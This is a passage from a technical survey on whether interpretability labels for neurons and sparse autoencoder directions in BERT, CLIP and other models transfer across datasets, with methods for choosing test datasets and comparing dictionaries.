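If the corpora were unrelated, about 0.5% of pairs would show a trend in all four, roughly a quarter of the observed 1.9%. The gap is much larger for trends that go the same way in every corpus. The count rose in all four corpora for 0.8% of pairs and fell in all four for another 0.8%. That total of 1.6% is roughly 25 times the 0.06% expected from unrelated corpora, which is good evidence that some directions in BERT are global.

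By the same figures, only 6% to 8% of the pairs that are monotonic in a given corpus are monotonic in all four. The true share of global trends is probably higher, because the test is strict. A word with 100 occurrences appears only about 20 times in each group, so a small random fluctuation can break the order.

The words with the most trends are mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is", "are" and "was". The patterns that carry over between corpora may therefore relate more to sentence type than to topics like songs.

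### Whether a better score or a broader corpus solves the problem

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that the choice of dataset matters but give another reason for the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the highest activations, so they measured what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall (the share of highly activating inputs that fit a label) but not precision (the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron).

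They illustrate the difference with a neuron that is active for pets and a dataset of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct label "pet", because all three images that activate the neuron show animals. Its precision is only 0.5, because it also fits the three images that don't activate the neuron. A list of top examples leaves those images out, so it can't show that "animal" is too broad.

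Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores by corrupting correct labels. In one test they added each label to random extra inputs, so that it covered about twice as many, and in another they removed the label from half of its inputs. A sound score should fall in both tests. Recall never fell in the first. Only five scores passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

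A better score would reveal some illusions within a single dataset. If neuron 221 had high activations for a few odd song questions and low ones for thousands of other song questions, the label "songs" would have low precision on Quora alone. A dataset-level concept is harder to detect. In the two-coordinate example, with a cutoff of 2, the label "songs" has perfect recall, precision and intersection over union on the question site. Recall and intersection over union fall to 0.5 only after the encyclopedia is added. An analyst therefore needs both better scores and additional datasets, because they address different errors.

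Another reply is that a sufficiently diverse corpus avoids the problem. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) searched 10,000 texts from The Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing, for top examples for neurons in GPT-2 and other language models. They argue that their approach may avoid the illusion, partly because of this variety and partly because they chose neurons closely tied to predicting a particular word. Each of their 50 sets of top examples drew on at least two of The Pile's datasets, and most drew on four or more. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text.

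The BERT results suggest that this could happen often. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of its top ten activations in one corpus with the range in another, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other. If the two corpora were merged, the top ten in those cases would all come from one corpus, and the list would not reflect the diversity of the combined data. Keeping a separate list for each dataset avoids this with no extra work.

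Even a large corpus may lack the inputs that would reveal a direction's meaning. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested prompts on SAE directions that had never been active on the dataset in use. The prompts were written to match each direction's effect on a language model's output. They activated 62% of these directions in one set of SAEs, but only 9.1% in another. Many directions that seemed dead were inactive only because the dataset lacked suitable inputs.

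In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. They tested it on 334 directions built from known concepts by asking another model to pick each direction's concept from ten options. That model picked correctly for 95.8% of directions when it read the generated texts, and for 61.4% when it read the passages that most strongly activated the direction in a corpus of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words).

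With generated texts, an analyst is no longer limited to what the corpus contains, but these texts are still top examples, with the same weakness on precision. Automated descriptions of SAE directions were also worse when they were based on generated texts instead of corpus passages.

### Evidence from images and from later models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the BERT design on images or on an image-text model, with several datasets, random directions and annotators who don't know which lists are which. The closest parallel in vision is *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which studied a network that classifies scenes. It named neurons by finding the labelled object whose position in images best matched where a neuron was active, first using the image collection ADE20k and then using another, Pascal.

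Of the 123 neurons that got a name from both datasets, 60 got very different names according to the main text, and 69 according to the supplement. One was a "pool table" neuron on ADE20k and a "horse" neuron on Pascal. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the label lists rather than the images. For example, ADE20k uses the label "autobus", so no neuron could get the name "bus" from it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts on each collection separately. Each direction identified its concept well on the collection it came from, but the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was only 0.078, so they were nearly perpendicular on average. Directions specific to each dataset would produce this result, but it doesn't prove that either direction fails on the other collection, because two nearly perpendicular directions can both track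 the same concept.

More recent tests on language models find partial transfer. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the SAE directions that 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian activate in Google's Gemma 3. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their combined active directions, against 13% for unrelated sentences, so many directions respond to meaning. But directions labelled as representing content failed to activate on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. Karne treats this gap as an upper bound, because selecting directions that were active on the English original favours English. Comparing Serbian's two alphabets avoids this bias, and the directions failed to activate on Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters.

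Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for neurons that indicate when a smaller Gemma model is giving a false answer. They ran the same procedure on three sets of questions and found no neuron common to all three. The general-trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, 29% of all those selected for either. This low overlap may partly reflect instability in the procedure, because when the researchers refitted it to resampled versions of the same questions, the selections overlapped by only 45% to 69% on average. Classifiers built on the selected neurons also worked better than chance on the other question sets in all six combinations, so the signal was more general than the choice of individual neurons, which was partly specific to the dataset.

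Something similar may hold for image encoders. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on SAE activations from ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on new photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. The activations remained useful for classification on these images, which is evidence that SAE directions carry information that transfers. But a classifier can combine many directions whose individual names are wrong, so the test doesn't show whether a name based on one dataset still fits on another.

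## Choosing the datasets for a transfer test

A second dataset is a useful test only if a false finding could fail on it. Most dataset-level directions would appear to hold on new photographs chosen by COCO's own rules, because the new embeddings lie in the same region as the old ones. Chest X-rays differ from COCO in subject, colour, captions and file format all at once, so a failure on them has too many possible causes. It is better to change one factor at a time and to keep distant datasets for testing how widely a claim holds after it has passed the earlier tests.

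### Four factors to change

Caption author and length are the easiest factors to isolate, because COCO's images have more than one set of descriptions. Google's Localized Narratives dataset has transcripts of spoken descriptions for every COCO image, and these are several times as long as the original captions.

A finding could appear to transfer to long captions because their embeddings mostly reflect a short summary. According to *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, long captions by people and by language models typically begin with a one-sentence summary and then add details. The original CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens, so any text after that has no effect on the embedding. Embedding each caption with and without its first sentence would show how much the embedding depends on the summary.

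A researcher can change image quality alone by saving the COCO photographs again at a smaller size or with stronger compression. Such changes can matter even when people don't notice them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on embeddings from 47 image encoders to recognise how each picture had been processed. With the best CLIP-type models, the classifiers picked the correct JPEG compression setting out of six more than 80% of the time. The type of camera leaves traces too. In one CLIP model, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% in an encoder trained to classify labelled images. Some of this difference may reflect what people photograph with their phones, but classifiers still predicted camera settings better than chance when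 the researchers masked 95% of each image.

A researcher can also vary the range of concepts within COCO by using its object labels to drop every picture with a kitchen appliance, or to sample pictures of dogs five times as often. The photographers and captioning rules stay the same. Testing concepts that COCO lacks requires another dataset, which usually changes the captions and image quality as well.

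Image domain is the hardest factor to change alone. ImageNet variants that show the same classes as sketches or paintings come close to isolating it, whereas medical and satellite collections change nearly every other factor too.

The largest candidates come from the web. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes 99.2 million photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Their subjects are unevenly represented. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that a classifier assigned about 44 million items to "Outdoor" and 11 million to "People". *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gives the sizes of several other collections, including LAION and DataComp, which both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

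| Dataset | Size | Main changes from COCO | Overlap with COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized Narratives (COCO part) | All COCO images | Longer, spoken captions | Same images by design |
| Flickr30k | About 32,000 photographs, five captions each | More focus on people and their activities | Same website, so copies are possible |
| DOCCI | 15,000 photographs, descriptions averaging 136 words | Long captions, new photographs | None expected, since one researcher supplied the photographs |
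| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million or 12 million pairs, depending on the version | Web images and web text | Copies are possible |
| YFCC100M | 99.2 million photographs | Users' own titles and descriptions | About 108,000 images |
| DataComp-1B, LAION-2B | 1 billion and 2 billion pairs | Web images, graphics and adverts with unedited text | Copies are possible |
| ROCO | About 80,000 images | Radiology images with captions from journal articles | None expected |
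| RSICD | About 11,000 images, five captions each | Aerial and satellite views | None expected |

The overlap figure for YFCC100M comes from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs built from the images that YFCC100M and COCO share. These shared images make up about a third of COCO's full collection. A sample from any other dataset should match the COCO sample in size and in captions per image, since both affect many scores, including those that compare two models.

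### Telling the datasets apart

A useful step before testing the finding is to check how much the new embeddings differ from the old ones, for example by training a classifier to guess which dataset an image comes from. Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced this task as "Name That Dataset" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained linear classifiers on simple image descriptors, using 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. The best one identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance.

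Much of this came from the datasets' different purposes, since some showed street scenes and others showed single objects. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped car pictures from five datasets, accuracy was still 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

Liu and He repeated the experiment with neural networks, using web collections built to be large and varied. They trained a network on a million images from each of YFCC100M, Conceptual Captions and DataComp, and it identified the source of 84.7% of new images. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, and guessing would give 33.3%. As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC100M alone. Accuracy on new images was then at chance, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

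They also tried all 20 combinations of three collections out of six. Accuracy was above 80% for all but the four that include both LAION and DataComp. A finding that holds on samples from both LAION and DataComp has therefore passed closer to one test than two.

Researchers disagree about what the classifiers pick up. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) took images from the same three collections, made versions that each kept only one kind of information, and trained a new classifier on each version.

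| Information kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of which object or surface is where | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

They concluded that the collections differ substantially in content. YFCC100M has more outdoor scenes, for example, and DataComp has more digital graphics.

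Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, instead attribute most of the accuracy to image resolution. Typical image sizes differ between the collections, and resizing every picture to a common size leaves traces of its original size. When they gave trained classifiers meaningless textures 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking all images to 112 pixels before enlarging them again lowered accuracy on real images from 84–87% to 68–72%, although this also removes some visible detail.

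Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted embeddings from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or captions, into three clusters. The clusters matched the three collections for only 47% of images, which they took as evidence that the collections differ little in content. That inference is too strong, because clustering finds the largest divisions in the data. Two collections with the same subjects in different proportions would not form separate clusters, yet a change in proportions is enough to change an SAE's dictionary. A classifier also reaches 63.8% accuracy from captions alone, which resolution can't easily explain. The collections seem to differ in both content and resolution, and we can't tell from a high accuracy alone which difference is responsible.

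For a transfer test, the classifier should use embeddings from the model under study, because differences that the model discards can't affect the finding. A linear classifier is enough to start with. Liu and He reached 76.2% by training one on the fixed outputs of a model that had learned only from ImageNet. The check has four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of images from COCO and the new dataset, and resize them all in the same way.
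2. Train the classifier on some of the embeddings and test it on the rest, with images and captions kept separate.
3. Repeat with two random halves of COCO. Accuracy should be about 50%.
4. Repeat after reducing both sets of images to the same low quality. A large drop suggests that image quality accounts for much of the difference.

An accuracy near 50% in the second step means the new dataset probably adds little. A high accuracy shows that the embeddings differ somewhere, but the difference may be unrelated to the finding.

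### Which differences can break a finding

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) worked out when a rule learned on one dataset is certain to work on another. In their set-up, every input has *n* features. A true rule *f* determines the correct label, and a learner picks a rule *h* that fits all the training examples. Both rules are sparse, meaning each uses at most *k* features. *A* is the set of features that *f* or *h* uses.

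If the old and new data have the same distribution on *A*, then *h* makes errors equally often on both, however much the data differ in other ways. The reason is that *h* and *f* can disagree about an input only because of its features in *A*. It remains to ensure that *h* is rarely wrong on the old data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most ε if the number of training examples *m* satisfies

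$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

Here *C* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension of the rules, which measures how flexible they are. The total number of features, *n*, appears only inside a logarithm, so a thousand times as many irrelevant features may only double the term *k* log *n*.

The new data must match the training data on the features that *h* uses as well as those that *f* uses. Suppose the correct label is *x*₁, and another feature, *x*₂, is 0 in every training example. The rule "answer *x*₁ if *x*₂ is 0, and the opposite otherwise" fits the training data perfectly. If *x*₂ is always 1 in the new data, this rule is always wrong, even if *x*₁ has the same distribution as before.

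The coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning, so a second version of the theorem is more relevant to image-text models. In this version, each rule can depend on a few directions, and the data must match on the whole subspace spanned by the directions of both rules. However, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to *n*.

The earlier example of the question site and the encyclopedia shows how demanding this is. The first coordinate has the same distribution in both datasets, so comparing them along the neuron's direction, (1, 0), would show no shift, even though the label "song" fails on the encyclopedia. The shift is in the second coordinate, which the theorem's condition covers because (1, 0) and the model's song direction, (0.6, 0.8), together span the plane.

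The basic theorem assumes that labels follow the same rule in both datasets and that some sparse rule is exactly right. Aaronson and colleagues also proved weaker guarantees for noisy labels and for data that match only approximately. All versions concern yes-or-no rules, such as "an activation above 0.3 means a dog". They do not cover claims about a concept's energy or a new dictionary fitted to the new data. The matching condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still hold on the new data when the condition is not met.

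Researchers can't fully verify the condition because nobody knows *f* for a real concept, but it still helps them choose data. Changing something that neither rule uses can't refute the finding. The features most worth changing are those that barely vary in COCO, because tests on COCO may not show that a rule depends on them. For example, nearly all of COCO's images are photographs, so a "dog" direction that works only for photographs would pass every test within COCO, and testing it on drawings of dogs would reveal the problem. In an SAE that keeps only the *k* largest activations, a concept's activity also depends on how strongly other concepts are active, and crowded scenes are a good test of this dependence.

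To illustrate the role of sparsity, Aaronson and colleagues used US census data to train models to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on people in Texas. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 100 features and fell to 77.3% with about 700, while accuracy on new Californians stayed near 88%. They present this as an association only, since they measured shifts in one feature at a time and don't know the true rule. Still, the result suggests that a classifier built on hundreds of SAE concepts needs testing on a wider range of data than a rule based on one concept.

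### Generating images for the test

Researchers can control which features vary in synthetic images. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) generated two datasets, SimCO and ComCO, to study how CLIP represents scenes with several objects. SimCO has about 85,000 images of 17 simple objects, such as cubes, cones and mugs, and ComCO has about 190,000 images of everyday objects. Each image contains two to five objects. One is larger than the others, and its position varies so that size isn't tied to location. The captions have a fixed form, such as "pizza and apple and desk".

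ComCO is a good second dataset for testing a finding from COCO because it changes the look and layout of the images but keeps nearly all of COCO's original object categories. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* gives the number of objects in ComCO as 72 but lists 90, which are COCO's original 91 categories without "sports ball". SimCO changes the objects as well as the look and layout.

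Abbasi and colleagues found that the image encoder is biased towards large objects and the text encoder towards the object mentioned first in the caption. In one test, they looked for the single-object text closest to each three-object caption from ComCO. With one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models, that text named the first object in 58% of cases, the second in 27% and the third in 16%. In the equivalent image test, the closest single-object picture showed the large object in 74% of cases.

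All eight models favoured the first object in captions from both SimCO, which uses simple shapes, and ComCO, which uses everyday objects. The finding therefore transferred between the datasets, but the strength of the preference varied. With five-object captions, NegCLIP, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, matched the first object in 85% of cases on SimCO and 46% on ComCO. Another model went from 61% to 29%. A model with no preference would score 20%. "CLIP's text encoder favours the first object" is a fair summary of these results, but anyone quoting the size of the effect should say which dataset it came from.

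ComCO's generated images don't look like photographs, so the rendering could explain a lower score on ComCO than on COCO. A comparison within ComCO is cleaner, for example between a direction's activation on large dogs and on small ones.

### When a concept seems to disappear

If a surfboard direction is almost never active on a new dataset, the dataset may contain no surfboards, or the direction may no longer respond to them. The researcher can't tell which from the activations alone and needs labels that don't depend on the direction, such as object annotations or a person's judgement. Captions are a weaker substitute because they often leave objects out.

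| What the labels show | Direction's activity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No surfboards | Rarely active | The dataset does not test the finding |
| Some surfboards | Active on them and on little else | The finding holds on this dataset |
| Some surfboards | Inactive on them | The finding fails |
| With or without surfboards | Active on other things | The name does not fit this dataset |

In the last case, if the direction is active on ironing boards in the new dataset, the researcher can check whether it is also active on ironing boards in COCO. If it is, the direction's name was too narrow from the start. Otherwise, something else about the images has changed what activates the direction.

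A random sample can miss rare concepts by chance. If one image in 1,000 shows a surfboard, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 3,000 images to reduce that to 5%. Searching the new source for a few hundred surfboard images is more efficient. The surfboards should take up about as much of the picture as they do in COCO, because Abbasi and colleagues' results suggest that a small board could have a weak effect on the embedding even if the direction still works.

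The images without the concept also affect the result. Torralba and Efros tested car detectors on the same cars but drew the pictures without cars from six datasets instead of one. The average precision of a detector trained on SUN09 fell from 67.6 to 53.8. Similarly, a "dog" direction could look less precise on a wildlife collection because the collection includes wolves. It helps to report the activations on dogs separately from those on everything else.

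### Copies and training data

If a photograph is in both COCO and the test dataset, its embedding is the same in each, so a finding from COCO will hold on it automatically. Suppose a direction identifies its concept with 90% accuracy on COCO and 60% on new images. If a fifth of the test images are copies from COCO, the measured accuracy will be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. Researchers can find copies, including cropped and recompressed versions, by searching for each test image's nearest neighbours in COCO and inspecting the closest pairs.

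The test data may also overlap with the model's own training data. A direction may then work on images that are new to the analyst but not to the model, and fail on images that are new to both. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP-based models match objects with the right attributes. On synthetic data, accuracy fell steadily as they moved from combinations in the training data to entirely new ones. For existing benchmarks, they used overlap with COCO as a stand-in for overlap with the training data.

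A LAION sample is a weak test of how an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION behaves on unseen images, because the model may have trained on those same images. YFCC100M has the same weakness for the original CLIP, because Radford and colleagues included a filtered part of it in their training data. YFCC100M and COCO share some images, so CLIP probably trained on some of COCO's photographs too. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so outside researchers cannot check whether it contains a given test image. Photographs taken after CLIP's release in 2021 cannot be in that training set.

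## Testing whether learned concepts hold on new data

With a dictionary fitted to COCO and a suitable second dataset, a researcher can test two claims. One is that the COCO concepts also describe the new embeddings. The other is that an SAE trained on the new data would have found the same concepts. A concept can pass one test and fail the other, so a full check includes both:

1. Apply the COCO dictionary unchanged to the new embeddings and measure how well it reconstructs them.
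2. For each concept of interest, check whether its name fits the new images that activate it, and whether new images that fit the name activate it.
3. Train a second dictionary on the new data with the same settings.
4. Match the directions of the two dictionaries one to one.
5. Compare the result with the match between two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed.

### Reconstructing new embeddings with the old dictionary

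Leaving the dictionary unchanged means freezing everything that turns an embedding into activations: the SAE's weights, the average it subtracts from each embedding, and any cutoff below which activations are set to zero. The cutoff is easy to overlook in a BatchTopK SAE, because during training an image's activations depend on the other images in its batch. Without a fixed cutoff, a concept could become inactive on an image only because other images in the batch had larger activations.

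The usual score for reconstruction is the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here *x* is an embedding, *x̂* is its reconstruction and *x̄* is the average embedding of the dataset under test, so the denominator changes with the dataset. Suppose the average squared error is 0.06 on both COCO and a set of X-rays, but the variance is 0.30 on COCO and 0.15 on the X-rays, because the X-rays look more alike. *R*² is then 0.80 on COCO and 0.60 on the X-rays.

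A dictionary's score on new data is better compared with the score of a dictionary trained on that data. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained SAEs on image embeddings from CLIP and two other models, using either ImageNet or Open Images, another large photograph collection. With 32 active directions per image, their ordinary CLIP SAEs had an *R*² of 0.775 when trained and tested on ImageNet, and 0.700 when trained and tested on Open Images. If an ImageNet dictionary scored 0.69 on Open Images, its score would be 0.085 lower than on ImageNet, but only 0.01 lower than that of a dictionary trained on Open Images.

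Jacquier and colleagues also applied their ImageNet SAEs unchanged to Open Images to test whether two training penalties still made directions more selective. They measured selectivity by how similar the images that activate a direction are to each other. In nearly every configuration, SAEs trained with a penalty still scored higher than ordinary ones. This shows that the benefit of a training method can transfer, but not that individual directions keep their meaning, because a direction that activated on zebras in one dataset and pedestrian crossings in the other could score well on both.

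Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary contains real concepts. As a control, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) trained SAEs on COCO images with their directions frozen at random values, so only the rest of each SAE could learn. On one layer of SigLIP, these SAEs left 14.0% of the variance unexplained, versus 9.6% for ordinary SAEs, but they needed 929 active directions per image patch instead of 223. *R*² is therefore more informative when reported with the number of active directions. If that number rises sharply on new data, the dictionary may be combining many poorly fitting directions to reconstruct unfamiliar images.

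### Checking a name against examples and non-examples

Top examples alone can be misleading, so Jacquier and colleagues also inspected ten images from the middle of each direction's range and ten from the bottom. In ordinary SAEs, the sets of images became less coherent further from the top.

The check also needs images that do not fit the name, in realistic proportions. Suppose a surfboard direction is active on 90% of images with surfboards and 2% of images without. If half of the images in a test set show surfboards, 98% of the images that activate the direction will show one. If only 2% of the images show surfboards, as might be true of a general collection, that share falls to 48%. The activation rates are the same in both cases; only the mix of images differs. A researcher who uses a balanced sample should therefore reweight the results to match the real proportions.

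*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a language model. The researchers looked for the SAE direction that best covered words and word parts starting with "b", and asked another model to describe what activated it. The description had an F1 score of 0.93 on a small sample that overrepresented relevant cases, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The direction was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", where the "b" comes later.

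### Classifiers built on a frozen dictionary

The earlier result that SAE activations remain useful for classifying sketches and artworks comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet embeddings from DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. They compared linear classifiers on the SAE activations with linear classifiers on the original embeddings. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent with the original embeddings, then with the SAE activations.

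| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.23 → 83.84 | 79.67 → 81.85 | 80.14 → 78.28 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 75.00 → 75.46 | 70.16 → 72.54 | 68.61 → 66.38 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 62.18 → 63.38 | 53.50 → 53.83 | 28.75 → 25.37 |
| ImageNet-A (deliberately hard photographs) | 58.19 → 61.83 | 42.07 → 39.56 | 5.00 → 2.61 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, sculptures) | 75.15 → 66.31 | 57.54 → 55.77 | 27.34 → 23.21 |
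| Average of the four shifted sets | 67.6 → 66.7 | 55.8 → 55.4 | 32.4 → 29.4 |

SAE features lowered average accuracy on shifted data for all three models, although the paper's abstract states that they improve generalisation to such data. Accuracy rose in five of the twelve comparisons on shifted data and fell in seven. With DINOv2, the SAE raised accuracy by 3.6 points on ImageNet-A but lowered it by 8.8 points on ImageNet-R. With CLIP, it lowered accuracy on both. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 2.2 points on ordinary ImageNet images but by only 0.3 points on sketches, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images widened even though accuracy rose on both.

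Some of the gains may also come from how the classifiers were trained. Olson and colleagues used the same training settings for all the classifiers and acknowledge that more tuning might have improved those trained on the original embeddings. They suggest that the ResNet did worse with an SAE because its embeddings are so specific to ImageNet. An SAE fitted to photographs might discard details that matter only in paintings. That would explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R, though accuracy on sketches did not drop for DINOv2 or CLIP. The effect of an SAE on transfer seems to depend on both the model and the type of shift.

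*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found similarly uneven transfer in a language model. SAE directions chosen to indicate whether a question is answerable worked inconsistently on types of question that weren't used to choose them.

### A concept that was missing from the training data

Sometimes the new data contains a concept that was missing from the SAE's training data. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and embeddings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They trained SAEs with and without pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish. They used labels to choose a combination of directions for each class, and counted an image as a tench only if every direction in the tench combination was active.

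When the training data included tenches, a single direction in a Top-K SAE (which keeps the *k* largest activations) identified them with an F1 of 0.98. Without tenches in the training data, the best combination of directions still reached 0.80. In SAEs that use a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed *k*, removing tenches lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. At 0.74, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.61, so most errors were missed tenches. Removing tenches hardly affected the other nine classes.

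This is encouraging for frozen dictionaries, since directions learned from other classes can partly make up for a missing concept. But the tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the original embeddings, so the result is probably close to a best case. Choosing the combination also required labelled images of tenches, so someone who did not know to look for tenches would not have found it.

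In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues created artificial embeddings outside the region that real images occupy. When these made up a fifth of the data, only 2.2% of them activated the chosen combinations on Imagenette. But weighting the artificial points more heavily when choosing directions raised the error rate on real images, from 0.041 to 0.066 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K SAEs. The artificial points may also be easier to reject than real unfamiliar images, because they lie in random directions.

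Zhang and colleagues distinguish between rejecting unfamiliar inputs, detecting known concepts robustly, and covering a whole concept. A tench detector could reject every X-ray and still miss two in five images of tench. A transfer test should therefore report false activations on new images, accuracy on the concepts the SAE was trained on, and recall for each concept separately.

They also compared SAE combinations with a linear classifier trained on the original embeddings. The classifier's F1 on Imagenette was about 0.998, against 0.897 for the best Top-K combinations and 0.752 for the best combinations from SAEs with a sparsity penalty. The researchers point out that the two methods did not receive the same amount of supervision, so the gap may not reflect information that the SAEs lost. The classifier used labels to set a weight for every coordinate, whereas the SAE method used them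 only to select directions. The classifier was also scored on the images it trained on. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same labelled images and test them on others.

### Training and matching a second dictionary

Only training a new SAE on the other dataset can show which concepts an analyst would have found by starting there. The two SAEs need the same type, size and sparsity, and their training samples need to be matched. If the new dataset has 11,000 images, the COCO SAE for this test should also be trained on 11,000 COCO images.

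A new dataset may also be too small to train a large dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that larger dictionaries reconstructed COCO test images better. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, larger dictionaries did worse for two of the three SAE types, probably because they overfit. Measuring reconstruction on held-out images from the new dataset would reveal this problem before any matching.

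Matching works as in the definition of stability. A method that needs less compute pairs each concept with the most similar direction in the other dictionary, without requiring one-to-one pairs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the two methods matched almost the same set of directions, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. That comparison was between dictionaries trained with different seeds. One-to-one matching is safer when a dictionary contains many near-copies of a direction.

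Near-duplicate directions can make a dictionary look more reproducible than it is. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested sparse coding, which optimises the activations for each embedding separately instead of computing them with a network. The basic version scored 0.84 for agreement between seeds on CLIP embeddings, but its dictionary had 9,270 duplicates and only a quarter of its directions were usable. The full version had about one duplicate and scored 0.78. Counting duplicates before matching avoids rating the worse dictionary higher.

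### Reading the result

Suppose that two COCO dictionaries trained from different seeds have a stability of 0.90, and that a COCO dictionary and a dictionary from the new dataset have a stability of 0.70 (these figures are invented). The first figure is the baseline for judging whether 0.70 is high or low, and the shortfall from it is 0.20. Three more comparisons help to explain that shortfall.

| Dictionaries compared | Stability |
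|---|---|
| Same COCO images, different seeds | 0.90 |
| Two separate halves of COCO, different seeds | 0.86 |
| Same new images, different seeds | 0.88 |
| COCO and the new dataset, different seeds | 0.70 |
| COCO and random directions | 0.10 |

The second row shows that using different images from the same source accounts for 0.04 of the shortfall. The third shows that dictionaries from the new dataset are almost as reproducible as those from COCO. If that figure had been 0.72, instability on the new data could have caused most of the shortfall. Instead, the change of dataset probably accounts for about 0.16 of it. The last row is above zero because some of the thousands of random directions will be slightly similar by chance.

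Very different patterns can produce the same average stability. If 60% of concepts match at 0.90 and the rest at 0.40, stability is 0.70 and most of the dictionary has carried over. Stability is also 0.70 if every concept matches at 0.70, but then every direction has turned by about 45 degrees. A histogram of the matched similarities distinguishes these cases. It also helps to report the high-energy concepts separately, selecting them once by their energy on COCO and once by their energy on the new data.

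A shortfall of 0.20 is evidence that the learned dictionary depends on the dataset as well as on the seed. The model has not changed, so the shortfall is not evidence that it represents anything differently. The shortfall also does not show that the COCO concepts fail on new data. A dictionary trained on X-rays will have no direction for kitchens, but the COCO kitchen direction may still work perfectly on any image of a kitchen. Applying the frozen COCO dictionary to the new data tests directly whether its concepts still hold.

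Two dictionaries can also describe the same structure with different axes. Suppose one contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the other contains (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each matched pair has a similarity of 0.71, yet both dictionaries span the same plane. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that directions that vary between seeds often lie in subspaces that recur. A claim about a subspace may therefore transfer even if claims about its individual directions do not.

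Seed baselines vary too much to reuse one from another study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained for a Llama language model with different seeds, shared only 30% of their directions. SAEs that keep the *k* largest activations were also more sensitive to the seed than those with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

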